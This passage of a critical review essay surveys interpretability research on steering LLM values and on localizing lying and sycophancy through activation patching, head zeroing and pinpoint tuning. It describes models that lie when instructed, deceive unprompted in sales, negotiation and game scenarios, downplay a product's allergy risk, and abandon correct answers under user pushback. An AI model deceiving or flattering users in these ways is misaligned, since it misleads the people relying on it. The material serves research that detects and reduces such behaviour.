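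In the example that Tlaie prints, from layer 14, the model recommended reporting the parent under both kinds of steering and without steering. Only the justification changed, so "moral compass" overstates what the steering affected. Five samples per layer is also few for this task, because answers vary even without steering. When Tlaie repeated questions to unsteered models, every model scored below 60% on a measure of how consistently its answers fell into the same ethical school.

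Tlaie describes activation steering as a form of activation patching, but SARA doesn't swap in an activation from a matched run, and Tlaie doesn't use it to identify which components caused the original answer. SARA shifted the answers more than Turner and colleagues' method did, and had less effect on other schools of ethics. This supports SARA as a steering method but doesn't show that any layer holds the model's ethics, since the change in reasoning would stand even if the best layers had no special role. Because the steering prompts state a moral theory, the intervention may work much like an instruction to argue from that theory.

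### A vector for each of Schwartz's values

The quality of a value vector depends on the examples used to find it. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4o for sentences that support or reject "security". The supporting sentences often used words like "digital" and "financial", which were rare in the rejecting sentences. Only 3 of the 25 most frequent content words appeared in both sets. A probe trained on such data could learn to detect a topic such as online banking instead of the value.

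ConVA uses matched pairs instead. GPT-4o writes a sentence that expresses the value, then rewrites it so that the character acts on the opposite value, keeping the setting and sentence structure as close as possible to the original. In one pair, a school principal introduces an anti-bullying programme in the first sentence and decides against it in the second. Each value has 100 pairs. For security, 17 of the 25 most frequent words appeared on both sides of the pairs.

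Jin and colleagues then train a probe on the activations at each layer. The probe computes a score $w \cdot e + b$ for an activation $e$ and converts it into a probability that the value is present. The steering vector is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, $v = w/\lVert w \rVert$. ConVA adds just enough of it to bring the probability up to a chosen threshold $P_0$:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\text{logit}(P_0) - (w \cdot e + b)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

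Suppose $\lVert w \rVert$ is 2 and the threshold is 95%, which corresponds to a score of 2.94. An activation with a score of −1, or a probability of 27%, needs a push of 1.97. One with a score of 1 needs a push of 0.97, and one already above the threshold is left unchanged. Ordinary steering would push all three by the same amount.

ConVA also has a gate, a separate classifier that estimates how likely the user's question is to involve values. If the estimate is too low, the model runs unsteered. Otherwise, ConVA steers at every layer where the probe's test accuracy exceeds 90%, except the last five layers, where steering made the text less fluent.

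The main tests used Llama-2-7B-chat and 100 open-ended questions for each of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o judged whether each answer prioritized the intended value, and the control success rate is the share that did. Jin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 29.6% in this rate, with at least 97% of answers fluent. Three people also rated 100 answers from each method. They found the intended value in 79% to 87% of ConVA's answers, compared with 47% to 52% for Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), Rimsky and colleagues' difference-in-means method. When the model was simply told to hold the value, they found it in 30% to 43% of answers.

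Without its gate, ConVA nearly wiped out the model's ability to answer questions from four subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The unsteered model scored 47.6%, ConVA without the gate scored 27.2%, and ConVA with the gate scored 45.5%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The gate prevented most of the loss by switching the steering off for these questions. A question that involves both values and facts would open the gate, and accuracy could drop again.

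Jin and colleagues also ran ConVA on vectors from the unmatched sentences, and it did worse. This is a good control for the examples, but it doesn't test the choice of layers or show that the model normally uses the probe's direction. The probe's output isn't evidence of either, because ConVA pushes each activation until the probe detects the value. The evidence that ConVA works comes from the judged answers, and it would hold even if the model normally represented these values in some other way. There is some sign that the model does, because the vectors for security and self-direction pointed in similar directions, even though Schwartz's theory puts the two values in conflict.

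### Picking out value neurons

Adding a vector to the residual stream changes everything downstream, so several groups have tried to find a small set of neurons for each value and edit only those.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, did this for the four groups into which Schwartz sorts the ten values: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Their method, ValueLocate, gives the model a description of a person who holds the value, or of a person who holds its opposite, and asks it to answer everyday questions as that person would. For each neuron it then compares how often the neuron was active under the two descriptions:

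$$\delta = p^{+} - p^{-}$$

A neuron counts as supporting the value if $\delta$ is at least 3 percentage points and as opposing it if $\delta$ is −3 points or lower. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4% of neurons met either threshold, which is at most about 57 of the 14,336 in an average layer. To strengthen the value, ValueLocate multiplies each supporting neuron's activation by $1 + 2\delta$ and sets any positive activation of an opposing neuron to zero. The activation of a supporting neuron at the threshold therefore grows by only 6%. Silencing the opposing neurons may account for much of the effect, but the main experiments always combine the two edits.

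A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they expressed the value. For openness to change in Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening the value with ValueLocate gave an average of 4.68 and weakening it gave 2.21. Editing equal numbers of random neurons made no substantial difference. The best of three existing methods that find important neurons for other purposes reached 4.42 and 2.35, about 84% of ValueLocate's range. ValueLocate is therefore only somewhat more effective, and unless the methods mostly picked the same neurons, several different sets of neurons can control the same value.

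Su and colleagues call their selection step "differential causal mediation analysis", using Vig and colleagues' term for activation patching. But at this step ValueLocate compares frequencies, which shows only correlation, and does no patching. The causal evidence comes only from the later edits. Some of the chosen neurons may just respond to words in the description.

*Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) also uses frequencies but looks for neurons that respond to one value and not to others. It records how often each neuron is active on texts about each of 12 values and calculates the entropy of that distribution. A neuron that responds equally to all 12 has the maximum entropy, 2.48, and one that responds to a single value has an entropy of 0. The method keeps the neurons with low entropy.

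A third approach, NeVA, selects neurons without observing them fire. Yang, Li and colleagues introduce it in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026). They train probes on ConVA's matched pairs and keep those with more than 95% accuracy. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so NeVA measures how closely that vector aligns with the probe's direction and selects the few percent of neurons with the strongest alignment, positive or negative. While the model runs, NeVA multiplies a selected neuron's output by 1.9 when it pushes the stream toward the value and by 0.1 when it pushes away.

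Unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct prioritized achievement in 6% of answers. ConVA raised this to 28%, and NeVA with these settings raised it to 52%. Yang and colleagues also found that CAA gave more consistent improvements than ConVA, the reverse of the ranking in Jin and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different models and judges, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

Editing the same number of random neurons left the model close to its unsteered behaviour. This control shows only that the direction matters, not that the model relies on NeVA's chosen neurons when it expresses the value unprompted. NeVA picks neurons because they push the residual stream along the probe's direction, so editing them is much like adding the probe's vector in small pieces. Random neurons mostly don't push the stream that way.

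### Value leakage

Yang and colleagues' main concern was that steering toward one value often strengthens others. They call this value leakage. Let $S_i(j)$ be the share of answers that prioritize value $j$ when the model is steered toward value $i$. The leakage from $i$ to $j$ is any increase over the unsteered model, and the leakage ratio divides it by the increase that the same method achieves when it aims at $j$ directly:

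$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; S_i(j) - S_{\text{base}}(j)\big)}{S_j(j) - S_{\text{base}}(j)}$$

The ratio averaged 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA over all pairs of different values. Yang and colleagues conclude that NeVA reduces leakage by about 40%.

Part of that reduction comes from the denominator. NeVA steers more strongly toward the intended value, which lowers its ratio even if just as much leaks. Suppose that steering toward power raises achievement by 10 percentage points under either method. Steering toward achievement itself raises it by 22 points with ConVA and 46 with NeVA, so the ratio is 0.45 for ConVA and 0.22 for NeVA. ConVA also gained little or nothing on some values, such as power and conformity, and a near-zero denominator can make the ratio very large.

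Their other measure avoids this problem. For each of Schwartz's four groups, they calculated what share of the leakage into that group came from steering toward other values in the same group. The share was 57% to 63% for NeVA and 21% to 34% for ConVA. An even split among the four groups would give 25%, so NeVA's leakage does seem to stay mostly among related values. Neither measure counts decreases, so neither would detect a vector for power that suppressed benevolence.

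Some leakage may also come from the texts rather than the model. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people independently chose which of Schwartz's ten values was the main one in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, and they agreed on only 62.4% of them. An answer about winning a promotion, for example, can express both achievement and power, so a judge can correctly find both.

### Coherent values or shortcuts

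Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tend to go together, so when steering toward one value also raises its neighbours, that can be a sign that the vector represents the value. A vector that raised achievement alone might only represent some feature that makes the model pick the expected answer.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested seven steering methods for such shortcuts. They built 26,428 examples covering 20 values, which divide Schwartz's circle more finely. Each example has a question, an answer that expresses one of the values and an answer that is neutral about it. Most of the value-expressing answers come from human-written arguments, and a language model wrote the neutral ones.

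Four of the methods derive a vector from the activations on the two kinds of answer:

- CAA takes the difference between the averages.
- SAS does something similar after a sparse autoencoder has split the activations into more specific features.
- SphericalSteer rotates an activation toward the value's direction and keeps its length the same.
- ODESteer moves an activation along a learned path in many small steps.

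The other three methods work from the model's output. OPT and BiPO use gradient descent to learn a vector that makes the desired answers more likely, and COLD-Steer approximates the effect of one training step.

For each method, Abootorabi and colleagues measured the average shift it produced for every value, subtracted the average over all 20, and calculated the cosine similarity for each of the 190 pairs of values. They compared these with the similarities the theory predicts. Neighbours on the circle are 18° apart, so their predicted similarity is $\cos 18° = 0.95$, and that of opposite values is −1. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured similarities, where 1 is a perfect match, and the gain, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the value-expressing answer.

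| Method | Match, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Match, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the first four methods capture the structure of human values, while the last three steer about equally well but may rely on shortcuts. On both models, the match with the circle separates the two groups. The claim of equal steering holds fairly well on Qwen but not on Llama, where three of the first four methods gained more than twice as much as any of the last three. ODESteer is the fairest comparison on Llama, because its gain was similar to that of the last three methods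 and its vectors still followed the circle to some extent.

Even the best match is moderate, since a correlation of 0.51 means that the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The reported p-value, below $10^{-13}$, is what the standard formula gives for 190 independent pairs. The pairs are not independent, because each value appears in 19 of them, so the true uncertainty is greater.

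The difference between the families remained when Abootorabi and colleagues recomputed the vectors from new examples, from paraphrases of every question and answer, and from a set in which most examples had only one value label. The last check matters most, because an example labelled with two neighbouring values would make their vectors more alike. They also found the same split with moral foundations theory, though there they could test only whether related foundations group together.

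I wouldn't lean on the word "shortcut", though, because there is another possible explanation.

 

An averaged vector includes every feature that differs between the two sets of answers, even those that don't affect the model's behavior, while a vector learned from the output only has to include the features that change the answer. The averaged vectors could therefore follow the circle partly because the texts do. On Qwen, the activations already matched the circle at 0.22 without steering.

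For a more direct test of behaviour, Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward each value and measured the effect on the other 19. The methods whose vectors followed the circle also tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposing ones, while the other three methods showed almost no such pattern. But across all methods and both models, the match with the circle predicted this pattern only slightly better than the gain in accuracy did. Its correlation was higher by 0.06 on one measure and 0.18 on another.

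They chose the layer where a probe and a measure of distance best separated the two kinds of answer. If the model processes values elsewhere, the gains in the table still hold, but the match with the circle describes only the vectors at that layer. The match was also weaker in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the kind of model people talk to, where CAA's fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

### Values with and without a prompt

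A model can express a value because its training made that likely or because a prompt tells it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) call the first intrinsic and the second prompted, and compare them in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. Jin and colleagues built their vectors from texts without such an instruction, while Su and colleagues told the model which value to adopt.

Han and colleagues collected 26,334 real user queries that touch on Schwartz's values and had models answer them twice, once with no system prompt and once with a prompt to prioritize a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The researchers then computed a difference-in-means vector for each condition, which gave an intrinsic vector without the system prompt and a prompted vector with it. To isolate what was unique to each vector, they removed its component along the other.

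They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with all four vectors and gave it Schwartz's questionnaire, both in its original form and with free-form answers. These are the average increases over ten values and five languages:

| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unique to intrinsic | +0.47 | +0.48 |
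| Unique to prompted | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the part unique to the prompted vector kept almost three quarters of the full vector's effect. In free-form answers, it kept half, about the same as the intrinsic part. So the apparent strength of prompted vectors may come as much from following the questionnaire's format as from values.

They also found that the difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors was similar for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Adding this common difference made models follow instructions more closely in general, including in translation tasks unrelated to values. ValueLocate finds neurons by telling the model to adopt a value, so some of those neurons could contribute to following instructions in general.

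The part that the intrinsic and prompted vectors share seems to represent the value itself better than the parts unique to each. The shared directions for the ten values roughly formed Schwartz's circle, while the unique directions did not. Han and colleagues also looked for neurons whose output vectors align with the shared direction or with either unique one. Amplifying the shared neurons often strengthened a value more than amplifying the unique ones. The part unique to the intrinsic vector mainly made the wording more varied. When steered toward achievement, the model often used "work" and "project" with the intrinsic vector, and "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one.

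Han and colleagues chose the layer by testing the options on the questionnaire, then used the strongest steering that lowered MMLU scores by less than 5 points. Scores on that questionnaire therefore likely overstate how well the method works, but the vectors also worked on separate sets of dilemmas and real user queries. Comparing shared and unique parts is a useful control for what a vector contains. It doesn't show that the neurons are the mechanism in ordinary use, because they were selected by the direction of their outputs and not by patching. If the neurons were wrong, the vectors' effects would remain, but the word "mechanisms" in the title would be hard to defend.

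### Steering toward one person's values

People rank values differently, so a model that gives personal advice may need to emphasize different values for different users. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used questionnaire answers from 959 people in the United States to select 152 profiles that differed from one another as much as possible. Each profile scores 19 values relative to that person's own average. The test scenarios came from a set of 1,501 in which two values conflict.

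For each scenario, a language model rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. Multiplying this rating by the person's score for that value gives a priority, and the two values with the highest priorities become the targets. Suppose a person who scores +1.2 on security, +0.5 on self-direction and −0.8 on stimulation asks whether to leave a steady job for a start-up. If the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1, the priorities are 1.2, 0.25 and −0.8, so the targets would be security and self-direction.

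Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared three ways to use the targets. The first was to name them in the prompt. The second kept that prompt and added a steering vector for each target. The third combined the prompt with preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. They tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO) and trained only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, for each value.

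All three did better than giving the model no personal information, the person's demographics or their complete value profile. Adding steering or preference tuning to the prompt gave the best results, and preference tuning performed best overall. The comparison is reasonably fair because the vectors and the adapters came from the same contrasting answers, and each was also tested without the prompt. Neither method required a circuit, so an error in locating one couldn't change the ranking. Poole and Jahanbakhsh limited steering to two values because adding more vectors weakened the effect of each and could make the text incoherent.

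Most of these studies measure whether an answer prioritizes a value but not how strongly, so a mild preference for tradition counts the same as an uncompromising one. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) introduces a calibrated scale of intensity, based on a large database of texts ranked by how strongly they express each value. An evaluator places a new answer on the scale by ranking it against texts from the database, so researchers can check whether a model expresses a value at the requested strength.

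*VALUEFLOW* covered ten models and four theories of value and found that some values are easier to steer than others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had the most trouble with self-enhancement, the group that includes power and achievement, and Jin and colleagues succeeded less often with power. Jin and colleagues suspect that the cause is the models and not the steering method, because their baselines also did poorly on power.

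## Patching a lying model into answering honestly

Research on honesty has used activation patching more than research on Schwartz's values has. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told Llama-2-70B-chat to lie, then made it answer honestly by patching 46 attention heads. Later studies tested similar heads in smaller models, and a few from 2026 looked at models that lied without being told to.

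### Getting the model to lie

Campbell and colleagues asked the model whether simple statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, were true or false. They kept only statements that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 judged correctly with a probability above 85%, so the much larger model being tested was unlikely to answer wrongly because it lacked the relevant facts. They counted the model as lying only if its accuracy fell well below 50%, the score expected from guessing, because scoring that low requires information about which answers are correct.

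When told to lie, the model tended to say "False" whatever the statement was, because it usually put filler words before "True". Campbell and colleagues fixed this by writing the start of its reply, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", so that the next token would be the answer. With this change, accuracy was above 95% with the best honest prompts and often below 5% with the best lying prompts. The same lying prompts worked poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

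### From five layers to 46 heads

The search had three steps:

1. Patch the attention heads in five neighbouring layers at a time, copying their activations at the last 25 tokens from the honest run into the lying run. Layers 19 to 23 had the largest effect and raised accuracy on scientific facts from 2% to 63%.
2. Patch all 320 heads in those layers except one, and check whether accuracy drops. Repeat this for every head on 50 statements. Leaving out a head lowered accuracy in 46 cases.
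3. Patch only those 46 heads, which are 0.9% of all the heads in the model. Accuracy on the full set of scientific facts rose to 83%.

Patching 46 heads probably worked better than patching all 320 because some of the others make an honest answer less likely. Leaving out certain heads in the second step had raised accuracy.

The list of 46 heads is fairly rough. With 50 statements, a head could qualify by changing a single answer. The search also misses redundant heads because it tests one head at a time. The 83% may be slightly too high. The percentages for scientific facts are consistent with a set of 159 statements, so if the 50 search examples were among them, they made up almost a third of the test.

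The other five topics don't have that problem. This table gives the accuracy on each topic with the prompts used in the search, and the share of the gap between the lying and honest runs that patching closed:

| Topic | Lying | Patched | Honest | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 4.4% | 83.0% | 96.2% | 86% |
| Cities | 4.5% | 68.8% | 83.9% | 81% |
| Companies | 3.1% | 72.1% | 98.4% | 72% |
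| Animals | 5.1% | 63.5% | 89.9% | 69% |
| Chemical elements | 15.1% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 62% |
| Inventions | 19.7% | 40.2% | 81.1% | 33% |

Patching failed most clearly on inventions, where the patched model still gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. The result for chemical elements looks almost as bad, but even the honest model was only 64.8% accurate on them.

The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the topic. With a different lying instruction and a different opening to the reply, patching the same 46 heads restored accuracy to 89.0% on inventions and 91.4% on elements. But with one prompt that told the model to answer "in an inaccurate manner", accuracy on companies was only 27.9% after patching, compared with 98.4% in the honest run.

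### How much the 46 heads explain

Campbell and colleagues don't report a control that patches random components. That control matters more than usual here because a patch that merely confused the model would raise its accuracy from below 5% toward 50%. The 63% from patching whole layers is only 13 points above that. Confusion can't easily explain the 83% from patching 46 heads, let alone the 98.1% that the same heads reached on scientific facts with the other prompt. Patching other groups of layers had less effect, so the location seems to matter, but the study doesn't show how well patching 46 random heads from layers 19 to 23 would have worked.

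The patch probably does more than copy a finished answer. Attention layers before layer 40 add little or nothing directly to the logits for "True" and "False", so the patched heads must act through later components. In addition, patching only the last token raised accuracy to just 8.8%.

In the early-middle layers, many probes trained on honest runs to detect whether a statement is true also worked on lying runs. After about layer 23, many gave the opposite answer on lying runs, with accuracy as low as 10%. The model seems to work out whether the statement is true and then reverse the result, with the reversal happening roughly in layers 19 to 23.

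Campbell and colleagues also patched lying activations into honest runs. With the prompts used in the search, this cut accuracy on companies from 98.4% to 9.3%. With an instruction to answer "in a deceptive manner", it cut accuracy only to 95.3%, even though patching honest activations into lying runs had raised it from 2.3% to 97.7%. Redundant heads would produce this pattern, so components outside the 46 heads can probably also keep the model honest under that prompt.

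The method has a drawback as a way to make models honest, because it needs an honest run of the same question, which already gives the honest answer. Inference-time intervention, another method from 2023, avoids this by steering at heads chosen with probes. The lie was also a one-token reply to a direct order, which Campbell and colleagues call a toy scenario. They acknowledge that the reversal could reflect truth, an intention to lie or just the choice of answer word. If they picked the wrong heads, the patched answers would still be more accurate, but they would not have localized lying.

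### Zeroing the heads instead

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) set heads to zero instead of using an honest run. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and told it to lie when answering factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. To separate lying from ordinary error, they compared the rate of wrong answers with the instruction to lie to the rate without it, which they called hallucination.

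The researchers first zeroed larger parts of the model. Chat models process a few formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply. Zeroing the MLP blocks at those tokens, in roughly the first 15 layers, often made the model tell the truth despite being instructed to lie. It had much less effect when the model was already answering honestly. By blocking attention between particular tokens, the researchers found that information about the subject of the question moves to the formatting tokens around layer 10, and information about words like "lie" moves there around layers 11 and 12. The last token then uses this information around layer 13.

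The researchers used a greedy search to find individual heads. They zeroed each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn and kept the one that reduced lying the most, then repeatedly added the head that reduced it the most in combination with those already chosen. This takes far less computation than testing every combination, but it can miss heads that matter only together. The test questions were ones the model normally got wrong less than 10% of the time and lied about more than 90% of the time when told to lie. With 12 heads zeroed, the rate of wrong answers under the instruction to lie fell to about the hallucination rate.

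In one longer example, the model was told to make up an answer about who Jeff Bezos is. It normally described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 attention heads zeroed it described the founder of Amazon.

Huan and colleagues don't report comparing the 12 heads with randomly chosen ones, although most heads had little effect when the researchers zeroed them one at a time in two of the layers. They also don't say whether they tested the 12 heads on questions that weren't used in the search.

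A bigger doubt is whether these heads are specific to lying. A head that picks up the word "lie" from the prompt might also pick up "answer in French". Removing such a head would make the model answer truthfully only because it no longer followed the instruction to lie. Zeroing the same heads while giving the model unrelated instructions would test this, but Huan and colleagues don't report such an experiment. They also don't report how removing the heads affects the model's other abilities.

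They did measure how steering affected the model's other abilities. They used 200 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt asking for a lie and one asking for the truth, to compute a steering vector for each of layers 10 to 15. Each vector was the direction in which the paired activations differed most consistently. At full strength, the vectors raised the share of honest answers under an instruction to lie from 20% to 60%, and reversing them lowered it to 0%. Accuracy on MMLU fell slightly, from 61.3% to 59.7%, but the model still lied in 40% of its answers when told to lie.

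Huan and colleagues then tried the vectors on a simulated salesperson whose instructions gave it a personality and a goal but did not tell it to lie. A simulated buyer asked about a rumoured defect over three rounds, and judge models scored the salesperson's honesty and how appealing the product sounded. Across 20 personalities, from "sell at all costs" to valuing long-term customers, steering toward honesty gave better combinations of the two scores than changing the personality did.

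In the published conversation, the product is a bicycle helmet that causes severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users. Without steering, the salesperson assures a buyer with sensitive skin that only "a tiny fraction" have had issues. With steering, it warns about the reactions in its first answer, but then makes up a list of materials and two alternative helmets, none of which are in the product description. The vectors evidently carried over, at least in part, from instructed lying to sales talk, but this experiment didn't test the 12 heads.

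### Lying or just reversing an answer

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, ran the random-head control that both earlier studies lacked. They also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but patched from lying runs into honest ones, with 20 instructions to lie and up to 100 examples each. They patched in each head's average activation over the lying runs instead of its activation on the matching question. An average should contain little about the answer to any one question, so if patching it in changes the output, the head probably carries something more general, such as the instruction to lie.

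Most single heads had little or no effect. The strongest were in layers 13 to 15, close to the layer where Huan and colleagues found information about the lie gathering at the last token. Patching a few of the top-ranked heads together produced most of the behavioural effect, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing. This is good evidence that a few heads in this model matter much more than others when it is ordered to lie. It doesn't show that patching them would make a lying model honest, since the experiment only ran in the other direction.

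Yang and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the heads are specific to lying. They computed the direction from false statements to true ones at every layer, separately for honest and lying runs. The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers and nearly opposite in later ones, the same reversal Campbell and colleagues saw with probes. The largest drop in cosine similarity from an early layer to a late one averaged 1.45, where 2 would be a complete reversal.

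Yang and colleagues then gave the model a puzzle that involves no dishonesty. Alice and Bob sit facing each other, a plant is on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side it is on from Bob's point of view. The direction from left to right reversed almost as much, with an average drop of 1.40, so the heads might help the model reverse any answer it has already worked out. Patching the lying heads during the puzzle would test this, but they patched heads only in the lying task. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports other patching experiments, which found that many heads important for ordered lies also matter for sycophancy.

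To study lies the model wasn't ordered to tell, Yang and colleagues gave it roles with a motive to deceive. In one, it played a Volkswagen salesman whose customer asked whether the company's rigged emissions test had been an accident. The directions for true and false reversed here too. They also trained a classifier on ordered lies to tell honest and lying runs apart by how activations changed from layer to layer. On the role-play, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This shows a correlation between the two kinds of lie, but they didn't patch any heads in the role-play, so the heads in layers 13 to 15 may or may not control those lies.

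### Lies that no one ordered

Most studies of strategic deception tell the model to deceive or push it strongly in that direction, according to the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) ran the patching experiment that comes closest to testing lies a model chooses to tell. They put four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, into five situations where deception gives an advantage: playing a card game called Bluff, guiding someone through a maze, giving investment advice, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer.

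The researchers first looked for the sentence at which a model commits to deceiving. They cut off its reasoning after a sentence, let the model finish 50 times, and counted the deceptive endings. If 10 of 50 endings are deceptive when the reasoning is cut just before a sentence, and 30 of 50 when it is cut just after, the rate has risen by 40 percentage points. They counted any rise above 30 points as a commitment. Human readers mostly agreed with the result: in a sample of 100 cases, the majority of readers predicted deception 26% of the time without the commitment sentence and 79% of the time with it.

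For each commitment sentence, Merrill and Srivastava took an honest continuation from the same point and used attribution patching to rank the attention heads. They kept the smallest set that at least halved the probability of the deceptive sentence, measured per token, in the card game. They then tested the same heads in the other situations. The table gives the average reduction in that probability there:

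| Model | Heads patched | Honest activations | Activations from unrelated lies | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 52.8% | 18.7% | 12.6% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 48.2% | 20.6% | 11.4% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 30.7% | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 77.3% | 69.1% | 28.8% |

Patching the selected heads worked clearly better than patching random ones in every model, and random heads from the same layers did no better than other random heads. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, activations from unrelated lies worked almost as well as honest ones, so most of the effect seems to come from simply disturbing those heads. Only the two Qwen models show a large advantage for honest activations.

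The measure also tracks only the probability of one exact sentence, so a model could drop that sentence and tell the same lie in other words. Some of the prompts come close to instructing the model to lie. The maze guide's prompt gives it the goal of earning more by keeping the explorer in the maze longer, and any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive.

Merrill and Srivastava tested whether steering changes behaviour, but only in R1-Distill Qwen-7B. They added a vector at the 32 selected heads for the first 50 tokens after the cut, starting from points where deception was likely. The share of deceptive endings fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. The model could still return to the lie once the steering stopped, so longer steering might reduce deception further. They didn't try the same steering at random heads, so it's unclear whether choosing heads by patching helped.

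Steering whole layers has given larger effects on uninstructed lies. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with a motive to make something up and steered layers 19 to 32 in the cases where it did. A vector computed from instructed lies turned 96.6% of these answers honest, and one computed from uninstructed lies turned 86.2%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 29 cases, in which the two vectors would differ by about three answers. Random vectors turned 35% of the answers honest on average, so steering results can be misleading without that control.

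A direction that detects lies well can fail to prevent them. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), an honesty vector cut false reports by AI agents from 77% to 52%, while the directions that best detected the lies didn't reduce them. *Rift* (2026) found a direction that separated lies from honest answers in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but subtracting it didn't restore the truth in any of eight cases.

None of these experiments finds attention heads using lies the model was told to tell, then patches those heads while the model lies unprompted. Merrill and Srivastava's situations would suit such a test because each one's rules automatically determine whether the model ended up deceiving anyone.

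## Sycophancy heads found by patching and used to reduce sycophancy

A sycophantic model gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly, much like a model told to lie, except that no one has told it to. Most experiments on sycophancy use one of two set-ups. In the first, the model answers a question correctly and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In the second, the user includes a wrong opinion with the question, such as "I believe the answer is B."

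### Pinpoint tuning

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used the first set-up. When the user doubted a correct answer, Llama-2-13B-chat said it had made a mistake 99.9% of the time and switched to a wrong answer 81% of the time.

They looked for the heads responsible with path patching. One prompt ended with the user's challenge, and the other with "I do think that's right. Are you sure?" They took one head's output at the last token of the friendly prompt, put it into the run with the challenge, and held every other head at its original value. They then measured the change in a score based on the logits of two possible openings to the reply, "Apologies" and "Yes":

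$$F = \frac{y_{\text{Apologies}}}{y_{\text{Apologies}} + y_{\text{Yes}}}$$

The strongest head they cite lowered this score by 5.1%.

The score is flawed because adding the same amount to both logits changes $F$ without changing how strongly the model prefers one opening to the other. For example, if the logits are 20 and 10, $F$ is 0.67. A patch that raises both by 10 lowers $F$ to 0.60, a fall of 10%, but the model is just as likely to apologize. The ranking may therefore include some heads that don't favour either reply. Using the logit difference would have avoided this.

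Their second test doesn't have that problem. They replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads, one after another, with averages over the friendly prompts. The share of replies in which the model apologized fell from 100% to 18%. Accuracy after the challenge improved much less, from 30% to just over 40%.

Pinpoint tuning then trains only the selected heads and freezes the rest of the model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues selected 64 heads, or 4% of the total. The training examples showed an assistant standing by a right answer and explaining it, or admitting that an answer was wrong. They used the same examples for full fine-tuning, and also tried tuning 64 random heads and training LoRA adapters across the whole network:

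| Llama-2-13B-chat | Admits no mistake | Keeps the right answer | School maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.1% | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.6% | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| 64 selected heads | 71.9% | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| 64 random heads (five draws) | 60.1% | 74.1% | – |
| LoRA adapters | 70.0% | 79.7% | 37.9% |

The first two columns cover only questions that the model answered correctly before the challenge.

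Tuning random heads produced 81% of the improvement in keeping right answers. The selected heads did better, by 2.7 standard deviations of the random draws on that measure and by 1.6 on admitting no mistake. But on accuracy across all questions after the challenge, the selected heads scored 47.6% and the random heads 45.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that only correctly pinpointed heads improve performance consistently. Their results support the weaker conclusion that choosing the heads well helps somewhat, but poorly chosen heads would still give most of the benefit.

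Localization may also be unnecessary for protecting the model's other abilities. Full fine-tuning damaged its maths and pinpoint tuning didn't, but neither did LoRA, which involves no localization, so keeping the update small may be enough.

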